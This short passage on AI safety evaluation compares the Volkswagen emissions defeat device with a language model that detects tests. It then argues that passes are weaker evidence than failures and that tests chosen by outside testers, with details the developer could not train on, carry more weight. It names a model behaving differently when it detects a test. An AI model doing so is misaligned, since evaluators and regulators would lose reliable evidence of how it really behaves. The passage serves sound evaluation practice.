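Test results can mislead when a system behaves differently during tests. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU later added emissions tests on real roads. Volkswagen misled regulators deliberately, but a language model that detects tests could produce similarly misleading results without anyone intending it.

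These objections weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If a model breaks a serious constraint in a realistic and avoidable situation, the developer has good reason to delay its release, even without knowing how common the situation is. A pass supports release only for situations like those tested, and only if the model had a real opportunity to fail. It is stronger evidence if an outside tester chose the details of the test, as in car approval, and if the developer had no chance to train on them.
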